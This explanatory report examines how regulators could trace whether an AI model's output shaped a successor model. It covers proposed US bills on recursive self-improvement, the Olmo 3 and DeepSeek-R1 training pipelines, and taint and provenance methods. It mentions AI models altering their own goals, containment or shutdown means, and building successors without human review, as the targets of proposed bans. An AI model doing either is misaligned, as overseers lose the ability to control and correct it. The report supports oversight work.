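# Tracking whether AI output enters the training of successor models

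## What a rule on AI-built successors would need to know

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their existing models to build new ones. An existing model can write examples for a new model to learn from, write part of the software that trains it, or pick the training settings. Since 2024, campaigners, researchers and members of the US Congress have proposed forbidding some of this use, limiting it, or making companies report it. Whoever enforces such a rule has to find out what an older model contributed to a newer one. An inspector can learn little about this from the finished model, because it is a very large file of numbers that does not show, for example, who wrote the training code. Most of the information has to come from records kept while the model was being built.

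Existing methods for keeping such records include dataset documentation, signed file metadata, code version history and computing cluster logs, each with its own specialists and literature. No published proposal appears to combine them into one scheme for checking whether one model helped to make another.

A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The term covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text or other material; fine-tuning, which then adjusts the model on a smaller set of examples; and reinforcement learning, which adjusts it according to the scores its attempts receive. If one model's output is used in training another, the first is the predecessor and the second is the successor. They can be the same model at two stages, as when a model grades its own answers and training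 then changes its parameters according to those grades.

Model output is anything a model produces that can reach a training run, whether as data, code or a decision. Data are the most direct route, since the successor learns from what the predecessor wrote, labelled or scored. A predecessor may also write the code that cleans the data, runs the training or tests the result, and that code may never appear in the training data. A decision may leave the least evidence. If a model recommends a learning rate (how large a step each adjustment takes), the trace may be a single number in a settings file, which a person could also have chosen. Yet such choices make up much of the daily work of AI research, which Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes as adjusting such settings, running thousands of tests and comparing what models produce.

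Suppose a company uses an older model, A, to help train a new one, B. A wrote a tenth of the examples in B's training data. It also drafted the program that feeds those data into the run, and an engineer then rewrote about half of the draft. A also ran some small trials and recommended one of five candidate settings, which the engineer accepted. A clearly helped, but most people would not say that it built B. In this report, a loop-closure rule is any rule that forbids training runs in which earlier models' output plays a specified part, limits them, or requires them to be reported. The name refers to the loop such rules target, in which models make better models, which make better ones again. A loop-closure rule has to draw a line between helping and building, and the proposals so far draw it in quite different places.

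### "No AIs improving AIs"

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for preventing AI from causing human extinction, contains an early and blunt version of such a rule. "No AIs improving AIs" is one of its four conditions for a response that would hold for at least twenty years. The other three are that AI systems must not be able to break out of their environment, must not be unbounded, and must not reach superhuman level at general tasks.

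In a short critique of the plan published in October 2024, the blogger starship006 quotes two purposes for this condition. One is to keep the feedback loops of AI development "slow and supervisable, understandable and manageable by humans", and the other is to stop a determined actor from using AI to break through government safety limits. The plan would therefore deny any AI "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". It would still allow AI to write "trivial functions" and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to correct typos, but it would prohibit using a language model to train itself by optimising its parameters.

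These examples show how the condition applies in the two extreme cases, but A and B fall between them. To apply the condition to A and B, an enforcer would have to establish everything that A did for B and then decide how much each contribution mattered, because a short piece of code can matter more than a long one.

The blogger starship006 argued that trivial AI contributions are hard to separate from major ones. A function that searches through training settings would count as trivial for the blogger, though such a search can improve a model a good deal. Many programmers let an assistant write the first version of a function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its contribution becomes major. The blogger therefore expected the boundary to be either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful,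 and expected laboratories to push against it as hard as they could because it would hinder their research. The blogger held this view only "semi-weakly", but events have strengthened it. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than four-fifths of the company's code, according to the company's own figure in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, so an exemption for typos would cover little of the work on that code.

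A law can still work with a vague threshold. Many statutes use words like "substantial" and "material", and regulators and courts decide what they mean case by case. That requires evidence about each case, so a rule that used the phrase "major role" would depend on detailed records even more than a rule with a sharp cut-off.

The plan's writers replied to the complaint by pointing to the policy that would put the condition into force. The policy applies only to "found systems", defined as AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, as opposed to AI or other code that people write by hand. They argued that this leaves most innocuous software untouched. A reader answered that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system of the day would count as found, because gradient descent, an optimisation method, finds their parameters. The reader seems to be right. The definition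 also leaves open the critic's question of how large a contribution has to be. An enforcer could use it only to determine which systems fall under the rule, which is easy to establish for A and B.

Another reader noted that governments can watch large data centres, but improvements in algorithms do not depend on them in the same way. An inspector may know that a large training run took place and how many chips it used, but still not know who or what devised the method.

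### Three bills in Congress

In 2026 the idea began to appear in American bills. The mildest of the three is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced on 29 August, according to MeriTalk. It does not prohibit developers from doing anything. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, signs memorandums with developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, so that it can test those models before release. Under the bill, NIST's director could sign such a memorandum only if it required the developer to disclose, on request, how far an AI system was "utilized to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the model under test. The director might, for example, ask for any measure of such use that the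 company already keeps routinely, an estimate of how much of that use happened "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the new model can do AI research autonomously.

The bill uses "self-improving" only in its title, so the drafters avoided having to define it. An evaluator would have to establish how much of the work on B involved a model, and how much of that part no person reviewed. In the example, the engineer reviewed the code and the setting. But if A wrote a million training examples, probably nobody read more than a sample, and the contribution that sounds most routine would then be the largest unreviewed one. The bill doesn't define review either, so an engineer who approves a change without reading it has arguably reviewed it.

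In his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Rep. George Whitesides promises that evaluators will understand "who is actually training and improving these models". But the bill would give them only an estimate and an account of how the company arrived at it. The company would not have to hand over the underlying logs, and a developer that signs no memorandum would have no obligations.

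A month later, Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, announced a much stricter bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. He summarized it for CNBC before there was a public text, and *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed the summary on 29 September. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that, "on their own", alter their central goals, their containment or the means of shutting them down. The ban would last until the federal government has safeguards in place and a new agency has approved the activity. That agency would license both training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disable safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties, which would give the records some protection.

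Applying the ban to the second group of models requires knowing whether the change happened "on their own", which depends on who or what started it and whether anyone with authority approved it. A's recommendation to the engineer would fall outside this group because a person had to act on the advice before the run could start. If A had written the number into the settings file and launched the run itself, B's parameters might be identical, and only a log of who did what could distinguish the two cases. The summary, as reported, contains no test for recursive self-improvement itself.

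The third and broadest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would have to submit plans to the department before starting development and get its approval before public release.

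The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, points out. The bill's prohibition relies instead on the term "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another, according to Roll Call, is a system's capacity to modify its own functions.

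The word "capacity" in S. 5493 means an enforcer would need different facts than under *A Narrow Path* or the Monitoring Act, which concern what A did for B. Under S. 5493, A would be unlawful because of what it is able to do, even if the company had locked it away and built B entirely by hand. A prosecutor would therefore look first to tests of A. The history of B's training run would also be evidence, because if A carried out much of the research behind B, it had the capacity to do so. That history would bear on guilt as well. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company whose own logs show a model doing most of its research would find it hard to plead ignorance. The department would also want to compare the plan it received with the actual training run.

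"Greatly accelerate" has the same problem that "major role" had in 2024. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had lately been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. People could disagree about whether doubling the rate counts as "greatly" accelerating it. "Automate" has no such qualifier, and the sponsors say in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems frontier laboratories develop today. That conclusion follows from the sponsors' description, and they may not object to it, since they also want a pause in advanced development.

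These bills will probably have to be reintroduced, because any that have not passed will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* listed that bill in September as H.R. 10180, with the status "Introduced". The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that deals only with recursive self-improvement. Such a bill would almost certainly have to define the term. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

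### What "recursive self-improvement" means

People use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself without help, as the futurist Naam observes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In the loosest sense, A and B already form a loop, as does almost any pair of recent models from the same company. In the strictest sense, which Hindustan Times describes, each version of a model produces the next, and human engineers never need to build another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes of "fully strong recursive self-improvement" as a possibility for 2027, wording that presumably allows for a weaker kind that has already arrived.

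An enforcer could show that a rule with the loose definition applies by finding a single record of A's output entering B's run. The strict definition requires a closed loop, so the enforcer would need a record complete enough to rule out a real human contribution at every step, and a single record of such a contribution would show that the rule does not apply. For example, Hindustan Times doubts that an AI will soon be able to negotiate for an undigitised collection of scientific papers. If B's training needed such a collection and a person made the deal, the loop was open under the strict definition. The two definitions also create different incentives, though this is an inference that no one has tested. A company under the loose rule gains by not logging what its models do, while one under the strict rule gains by logging as much human involvement as it can, including signatures that mean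 very little.

Definitions between the loose and strict ones require a measurement. Lau and colleagues write that the FRONTIER Act's new duties would concern AI systems that help to build new models "with little human involvement", and "little" implies a share of some total. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its systems completed 26% of its AI research under only general direction. That figure would place the company inside the loose definition and outside the strict one. Whether it meets the middle one depends on what the company counts.

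Supporters of S. 5493 disagree about what counts as the self-improvement it would ban. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Khanna, who also backs the bill, described its target as "AI that can train itself" in an interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, and said this is something "we don't have the capability to do right now". In their press release, Casar and Sanders treat automated AI research as something that has already happened in the past few months. If Khanna is right, the ban on self-improvement restricts nothing today and an enforcer would be watching for a first occurrence, whereas on the sponsors' account there are already violations to find.

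Some researchers have asked for measurements before any ban. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among more than twenty people who wrote a paper on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which automated research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, lists their priorities as transparent reporting with independent auditors inside the companies, ways to restrain a rapid acceleration, and preparation for one. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account, the mandatory reports would cover the share of research that is automated, the pace of progress, the division of research spending, and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. To report the last item, a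 company would have to record whether a person or an AI made each important decision.

Nearly all of these definitions concern research and development, which is broader than a training run. Suppose A ran an experiment in March that led the company to drop a certain design, and B's training run began in September. A has influenced B, but the files of B's run contain no trace of it. An enforcer would need a lineage record (a stored statement of an item's sources, its maker and the process behind it) for the decision as well as for the files. Training examples written by A, in contrast, are in the files of B's run, and B learns from them directly, but it is unclear whether writing them counts as "research". The Monitoring Act probably covers them, because it uses the words "facilitate" and "development". The first trait in S. 5493 may not, and a company could argue that a model that only writes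 practice questions has automated no research.

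## How model output gets into training data

A model can shape its successor's training data by writing some of the text or by judging text from other sources. Only the first method leaves the model's own words in the data for an inspector to find. If a model scores ten million web pages and the developer keeps the million with the highest scores, the model may have changed the successor considerably without writing any of the text.

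Many training runs use both web pages and model-written text. Some of the best-documented examples come from Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released with the training data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages, followed by a much shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, meant to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. The developers saved exercises such as question-and-answer pairs, many of them written by models, for the later stages.

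### Text that a model wrote

In rewriting, the developer gives a model a web page that a person wrote, with instructions to clarify it or turn it into another form, and trains the successor on the result. The Olmo team made a dataset called CraneMath by having Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrite a collection of mathematical web pages, which yielded 5.6 billion tokens. They also had GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. The successor gets a person's facts and methods in a model's wording, possibly with a model's errors. A lineage record for such a text needs to list at least two sources, the page and the model. It should probably include the prompt too, since a request to fix the formatting leaves the model much less freedom than a request to write an exam question.

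Before the Olmo team made CraneMath, another group had rewritten the same pages with Meta's Llama models. That dataset did well in the Olmo team's trials, but it came with extra licence restrictions because Llama had generated it, so the team repeated the work with Qwen3. Companies therefore already have a commercial reason to know which model generated a dataset, whether or not any loop-closure rule passes.

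A wholly synthetic document usually has a seed, though it has no source page. For a dataset called TinyMATH, the Olmo team generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions. They then generated Python programs that solve the new problems, and English conversations about the solutions, for about 1.14 billion tokens in all. A conversation in this set is three steps from the nearest human-written text. If its record listed only the immediate parent, an inspector would find a program and have to follow two more links to reach the original problem.

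Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers now often want the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. The Olmo team collected reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on problems whose answers a Python program could check, and dropped the cases where the answer was wrong. Their midtraining data also include reasoning from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. When the teacher comes from another company, the developer can record its name and the date of each request, but usually doesn't know what went into making it, and so can't trace the data back further than the company that sells access to the teacher.

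A developer can also train a model's successor on the model's own output. In rejection sampling, the developer asks the model for many answers to each question and trains the successor on the correct ones. The model writes all the answers, but an answer key, a set of tests or a second model determines which are kept. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that training on self-generated text works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse results elsewhere. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the check. A record of only the answers kept would omit both what checked them and how many others failed.

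Conversations with users contain both human and model text. A developer that trains on whole conversations also trains on the replies, which came from whatever model the company was offering at the time, probably a direct predecessor. A developer can avoid this by keeping only the users' questions, though these may still include text pasted from another chatbot. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one dataset whose questions came from public collections and from users who had agreed to share their data.

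Developers can train on AI text unintentionally when they use web pages. DeepSeek pre-trained V3-Base, the model underneath R1, on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data. Its researchers found that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and they acknowledge that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied what happens when several companies repeatedly train on web data that includes each other's model output. In their mathematical model and experiments, a model could learn things found only in a competitor's private data, because the competitor's model output containing them was on the web. The models also became more alike on tasks they shared. A loop-closure rule would miss this route if it covered only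 deliberate use, but extending it to all use would probably make it apply to every model trained on recent web pages.

Olmo 3's training data contains a much larger borderline case. About 805 billion of its pre-training tokens, or 13.6%, came from academic PDFs, which the team converted to text with olmOCR, a program that uses a vision-language model to transcribe page images. People wrote the papers, but a model produced nearly all of those tokens. If a rule counted model-produced tokens without an exception for transcription, Olmo 3 would score almost 14% even without any synthetic data.

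### Judgements that leave no text behind

Developers use models to choose among human documents because there are too many for people to read. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to give every web page a quality score. Their examples of good text came from ELI5, a set of explanations that people wrote on Reddit, and from OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, which consist largely of chatbot text. Their examples of ordinary text were a sample of the web. The team used the scores to sort the pages on each of 24 topics into 20 quality levels. In one illustration of this method, they discard the lowest 40% of pages and show the model the top 5% seven times. Human pages that resemble a chatbot's answers probably scored higher as a result, but this process did not add the classifier's chatbot examples to the training data.

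Models also removed documents. Google's Gemma 3 checked the beginning of each PDF for personal information, and rules based on its answers removed 4.9% of the documents at that stage. Even a thorough description of the finished dataset would leave out these documents, so the developer would also have to keep their scores to show what Gemma did.

The proportions of the data mix also depended on models. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different blends of sources and topics, measured how each performed, and used the results to predict the best blend for the real run. If measurements taken on a trial model count as its output, nearly every careful training run has predecessors, and a rule covering any use of model output would apply to the whole industry.

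AI feedback supplies scores for reinforcement learning. For tasks without a right answer, the score often comes from a reward model, which learns from examples of preferred and rejected answers. To get these examples, DeepSeek had its chat model, V3, rate pairs of candidate answers to each question. V3 rated each pair four times, with the order randomised because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. DeepSeek averaged the ratings and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It trained the reward model on these pairs, then used the reward model's scores to train R1. V3's preferences therefore reached R1 through two training runs, as numbers rather than text.

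Chen and colleagues use "verifier" for a checker with guarantees, such as a program that tests a mathematical proof, and "judge" for a model whose assessments carry no guarantee. This distinction would be useful in a record of such scores, because a successor that learned from a verifier is influenced little by another model's preferences, even if it practised on millions of its own answers.

That distinction is less clear when a model builds the verifier. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites, but the sites do not publish the tests they use to mark solutions. The researchers therefore had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate tests. They discarded tests that failed solutions known to be correct and chose the ones that caught wrong solutions. The tests determine which solutions count as correct, so V2.5 influenced what a successor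 would learn, even if the successor was never trained on V2.5's code.

Models can also create the training tasks. In self-play, a model generates its own problems or opponents, and some researchers start this loop with an existing model and no other data. The model-written problems become part of the successor's training text, where a search could find them. To find model-written tests, an inspector would have to examine the scoring program.

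### DeepSeek-R1 as a lineage

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper names enough intermediate models to draw most of a lineage graph, the network of records that leads from a finished model back to its sources. The graph starts with V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers first trained it with reinforcement learning alone and called the result R1-Zero. Fixed rules scored the model's attempts for correctness and format. At each of 10,400 steps, it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million in total. These attempts served as training data, but the model generated them during the run, so no dataset prepared beforehand could have listed them.

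R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was poor and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within an answer. The researchers therefore used its output to train a better model. They gave it thousands of questions, sampled several solutions to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. V3 then tidied the reasoning and wrote fuller summaries. People also rewrote some solutions in a more conversational style, a language model followed their examples to rewrite more, and people checked its output. Each of these "cold-start" samples would be hard to attribute to a single author, and the paper gives their number only as "thousands".

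Fine-tuning V3-Base on the cold-start samples produced a model called Dev1, and reinforcement learning turned Dev1 into Dev2. The researchers then sampled many solutions from Dev2 and kept about 600,000 correct ones. Where fixed rules could not check an answer, V3 compared it with a reference answer. They added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks. Some of these came from V3's fine-tuning data, and for certain tasks V3 wrote the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the combined 804,745 samples, or about 4.3 billion tokens, produced Dev3, and a final round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

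| Model | Initial parameters | Model output in its training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Its own attempts, with scores from fixed rules |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Thousands of R1-Zero solutions, after edits by V3 and people |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Its own attempts, with scores from fixed rules |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | About 600,000 solutions from Dev2 and 200,000 general samples, some from V3 |
| R1 | Dev3 | Its own attempts, with scores from fixed rules and from reward models |
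| Six smaller models | Qwen and Llama models | The same 800,000 or so samples as Dev3 |

R1 inherited no parameters from R1-Zero, Dev1 or Dev2. Both rounds of fine-tuning started again from V3-Base, so those three models influenced R1 only through text. Someone tracing R1's saved parameters backwards would find Dev3 and V3-Base but miss the other three. Yet the text transferred most of the ability. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, V3-Base scored 15.6% when R1-Zero's training began. Dev2 scored 74.0%, and Dev3, which started again from V3-Base and learned from Dev2's solutions, scored 78.1%. The 4.3 billion tokens that made this difference equal about 0.03% of V3-Base's pre-training data.

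This pipeline meets the loose definition of recursive self-improvement at several points, but it never meets the strict one, because people designed every stage and edited some of the data by hand. Applying a rule based on the size of each contribution would require figures that the paper doesn't give for these samples, such as how many of the 600,000 answers V3 judged and how much of the general data it wrote.

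The graph also includes other companies' models. The six smaller models started from Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. The largest started with Llama's parameters and learned its reasoning from DeepSeek's model. V3-Base may itself have learned from the output of OpenAI's models on the web. No single company could have supplied the complete record for any of these models.

### How much synthetic text developers report

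The Olmo team published a token count for every source in their midtraining mix. The sources labelled synthetic add up to about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens. Mathematics accounts for about 19 billion, question answering for 14 billion, Python code for 10 billion, reasoning for 8 billion and instructions for 6 billion. Not all of this text was written by a model, because the total includes 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection made by fitting existing benchmark questions into templates. Without Flan, the figure is about 52.5 billion.

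Model-written text makes up about half of Olmo 3's midtraining data and about 1% of all the data used to train the base model. A rule with a percentage threshold would have to specify whether it applies to one training stage or to all the training data. Token counts are also a poor guide to how much the text affects a model. In a short trial that used 5 billion tokens from a mostly synthetic math dataset, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, rose 38.2 points from its score before the trial.

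The Olmo team made that mathematics set for their previous model, Olmo 2. The Olmo 3 paper's table lists it on one line as 10.7 billion tokens, without showing which models helped produce it or how. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that test whether a model trained on a given text, gives the breakdown. GPT-4o generated one part and a small Qwen model generated two others. For a further part, a classifier trained on GPT-4o's annotations selected the documents.

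The volumes of synthetic data that other teams report vary widely. The Olmo team took 5 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers from a pool of 487 billion in Nemotron-CC, a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia. *MidTool* (2026) describes a 20.3-billion-token dataset for teaching models to use software tools. For its web pages, PDFs and code, it counts the tokens kept from the source separately from those that synthesis added. Separate counts are more useful to an enforcer than a single label because they show how much of a mixed document came from a person. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes specialising DeepSeek-V4-Flash in planning and scheduling problems. The team trained the model further on domain texts and on synthetic documents whose answers a conventional solver had verified. They then fine-tuned it on only 10,000 samples, generated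 partly by distilling the model itself. The model's average score on four benchmarks rose by 11.27 points, to 71.81%.

Companies that keep their training data private disclose far less about it, and some have become less open over time. Vu and colleagues compared the descriptions released with successive models. Meta's first Llama paper named its sources, including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned only public data, licensed data and "information from Meta's products and services", which may include conversations with its chatbot. OpenAI gave no information about the data behind GPT-4. Microsoft's papers on its Phi models acknowledge synthetic text, but Vu and colleagues found that papers on models published after 2023 generally omit the details of training data. An outsider could not reconstruct even a rough equivalent of the R1 table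 for most of the models that the bills in Congress target.

### Model collapse

Developers have their own reason to record which data came from models. In the original experiments on model collapse, which Vu and colleagues summarise, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model only on the output of the generation before. Quality fell until the models produced nothing meaningful. A model seldom generates the rare items in its training data, so each generation saw fewer of them than the last. Later researchers kept the original human data and added the generated text to it, and the loss of quality levelled off. In linear regression, the simplest case, each generation adds the same amount of error if it replaces the data, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the generations contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the original error, so the total never exceeds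 π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error. Other researchers have since claimed that the same limit holds well beyond linear regression. Vu and colleagues consider complete replacement unrealistic, and think that developers draw a sample of fixed size from old and new data together. To keep enough human text in that sample, a developer has to know which items people wrote, and a page scraped from the web today rarely includes that information.

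## Testing a training run against its lineage graph

Even with perfect records, a developer needs a rule for interpreting them to tell whether a training run broke a loop-closure rule. Model A's part in making model B looks small if we count training examples, but total if we count every file that passed through A's code. An enforcer needs a way to join separate lineage records into a graph, a rule for passing labels along it, and a test with a defined result. Computer scientists have worked on the graph and the labels for decades, mostly to protect secrets and explain the results of database queries. They did not design their methods for training runs, so applying them to B is an extrapolation.

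### Building the graph

In a modified version of the example, B's training data come to 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 7 trillion are from crawled web pages, 2 trillion are A's rewrites of other web pages, and 1 trillion are from human-written books and articles that the company has licensed.

The graph starts with a node for each item, meaning any stored thing that could affect the run. Items include each web page, A's rewritten version, the prompt, the settings file and A's saved parameters. An item that changes gets a new node, so a model saved at two points in its training counts as two items.

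A process node stands for one run of a program, such as the job that rewrote a batch of pages or the training run itself. It links to the items it used, and each item it produced links back to it. Together these links mean that the product "was made from" the inputs. Agent nodes stand for whoever started or approved a process: a person, a company or an AI system. A's parameters are an item that the rewriting job used, and if A launched the job itself, A is also the job's agent.

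The graph also needs nodes for decisions. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) describe a "decision–action lineage" that runs from source data through inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Without such entries, the settings file for B would link only to the engineer who saved it, and A's recommendation would be missing from the graph.

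An inspector who follows the links backwards from B reaches the training run, then a rewritten page, the rewriting job and finally A. Every link leads to something earlier, so the graph contains no cycles. The loop that the rule is about appears as a chain in which A helps to make B and B helps to make the next model.

Whoever builds a lineage graph has to choose how finely to divide the items in it. *Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications* describes how too coarse a division produces a mass of false connections in computer security, which it calls "dependence explosion". For example, if a web server opens a secret file and later sends a packet to the internet, a log of files and processes connects the two, even though the packet may contain nothing from the file. A cleaning job that reads a folder with one model-written page among a million human-written ones would have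 the same problem, because every page it output would be linked to the model.

Tracking single bytes avoids this problem but is slow. *podft* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the slowdown on large programs at more than a factor of ten, which no developer would accept for a frontier training run. One node per document is probably a workable compromise. At an average of 1,000 tokens per document, B's data would need 10 billion nodes. Formats for writing such graphs already exist.

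### How taint spreads

Taint is a label that marks an item as model output and passes to whatever is made from it. In the simplest version, a result receives every label that any of its inputs had:

label(result) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input n)

If A's parameters carry the label {A}, every page A rewrites carries it as well. A page that already contained text from another model, C, is labeled {A, C} after the rewrite.

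This rule follows *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), in which Denning wanted to stop secrets from leaking out of computers. She assigned every object to a class and defined how classes combine. If the classes are levels, such as confidential and secret, a result takes the highest level among its inputs. If they are sets of properties, such as medical and financial, a result takes every property of its inputs. Mathematicians call this structure a lattice and the combined class the "join" of the inputs' classes.

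The links in Denning's model are transitive. If information may flow from one class to a second, and from the second to a third, the model must also allow it to flow directly from the first to the third. Otherwise, two permitted steps would produce a forbidden flow. In a lineage graph, transitivity means that a file keeps its label even if someone copies it twice, and that B inherits the labels of A's predecessors and of their predecessors.

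The join does not depend on what the process did to its inputs, so a faithful transcription of a human-written PDF gets the same label as an essay that A made up. In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley call it "overtainting" to mark a value that did not come from the source, and "undertainting" to miss one that did. They add that it is often easier to decide when to introduce taint than when to remove it. For example, A drafted the data loader and an engineer rewrote half of it. If someone rewrites the rest, no line by A will remain, but the new version will still have been made from the old one. Some of the systems Denning reviewed never lowered an object's class, even after a program had replaced all of its contents.

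Taint tracking that follows only copying misses many information flows. Denning's example is the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts at a nonzero value, its final value shows whether a was zero, even if the program skipped the assignment. She calls this an implicit flow, as opposed to an explicit flow, in which a program transfers data directly. A page filter creates implicit flows. If A chose which crawled pages to keep, a system that tracks only copying would report all 7 trillion tokens as untainted.

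Following every influence causes the opposite problem, because it tags too much. *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) gives the example of a program that copies a line of text and turns plus signs into spaces. Each character of the input, "Hello+World", has its own tag, and each character of the output should end up with one tag. Under the standard rule for implicit flows, every letter of "World" also picks up the plus sign's tag, because the program made a choice at the plus sign and everything after it formally depends on that choice. The paper also cites a debugging tool that was meant to find the inputs responsible for a failure but, for one program, marked almost all of about 15 million inputs. Many tools therefore ignore this type of influence. In a training pipeline, if engineers had to pass a single test written by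 A before they could change any code, every later change could be tagged as influenced by A.

Hough and Bell propose a rule that ends a choice's influence sooner. It had the best combined score for missed and false marks on 43 of their 48 tests. But they say that over-tainting is "ill-defined", because it depends on which relationships the user cares about. The amount of information that passes doesn't determine what should be marked either. Whether a number is odd or even reveals very little about it, but a taint tracker should mark that result because the program computes it directly from the number. A judge model's yes or no on a candidate answer carries just as little information, but it can determine whether that answer enters the successor's training data.

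Developers of taint systems hand-write most of the rules for how taint spreads. Yan and Yin surveyed several existing systems and found that every one either missed real flows or reported false ones. An enforcer can avoid some of these errors by keeping separate labels for "A wrote this", "A selected this" and "A's code handled this", and deciding later which labels the rule being enforced covers. This requires a record with more structure than a set of names.

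### Provenance semirings

Database researchers had a similar need and had developed separate bookkeeping methods to track whether a query result holds, how many copies of it there are, and which source records it came from. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) showed that all these methods perform the same calculation on different symbols. A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow the rules of school algebra, except that subtraction need not be possible. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains that multiplication means a result used two sources together, and addition means it could have come from either.

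Green and colleagues take a small table whose rows are named p, r and s, and run a query that combines rows. One result gets the record 2r² + rs. The query can produce this result in three ways, two of which use row r twice while the other uses r and s together. From this expression a user can get several answers by substitution:

- **Whether the result holds.** Replace r and s with true or false. The result holds whenever r is present, with or without s.
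- **How much of it there is.** If the table contains five copies of r and one of s, the query returns 2 × 25 + 5 = 55 copies.
- **By which path it arose.** Each term of the expression is one way, or a group of equivalent ways, to derive the result.

Substitution provably gives the same answer as rerunning the query with the other type of bookkeeping, as long as the query is "positive", meaning that it combines and selects records but never subtracts them.

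Another result of the same query has the record 2s² + rs. A plain list of contributors is {r, s} for both results, so it doesn't show that deleting r, which amounts to setting it to zero, removes the first result but not the second. Green and colleagues listed "deletion propagation" among the purposes of their method in a 2007 talk, and for a database it shows what would have happened without a given source.

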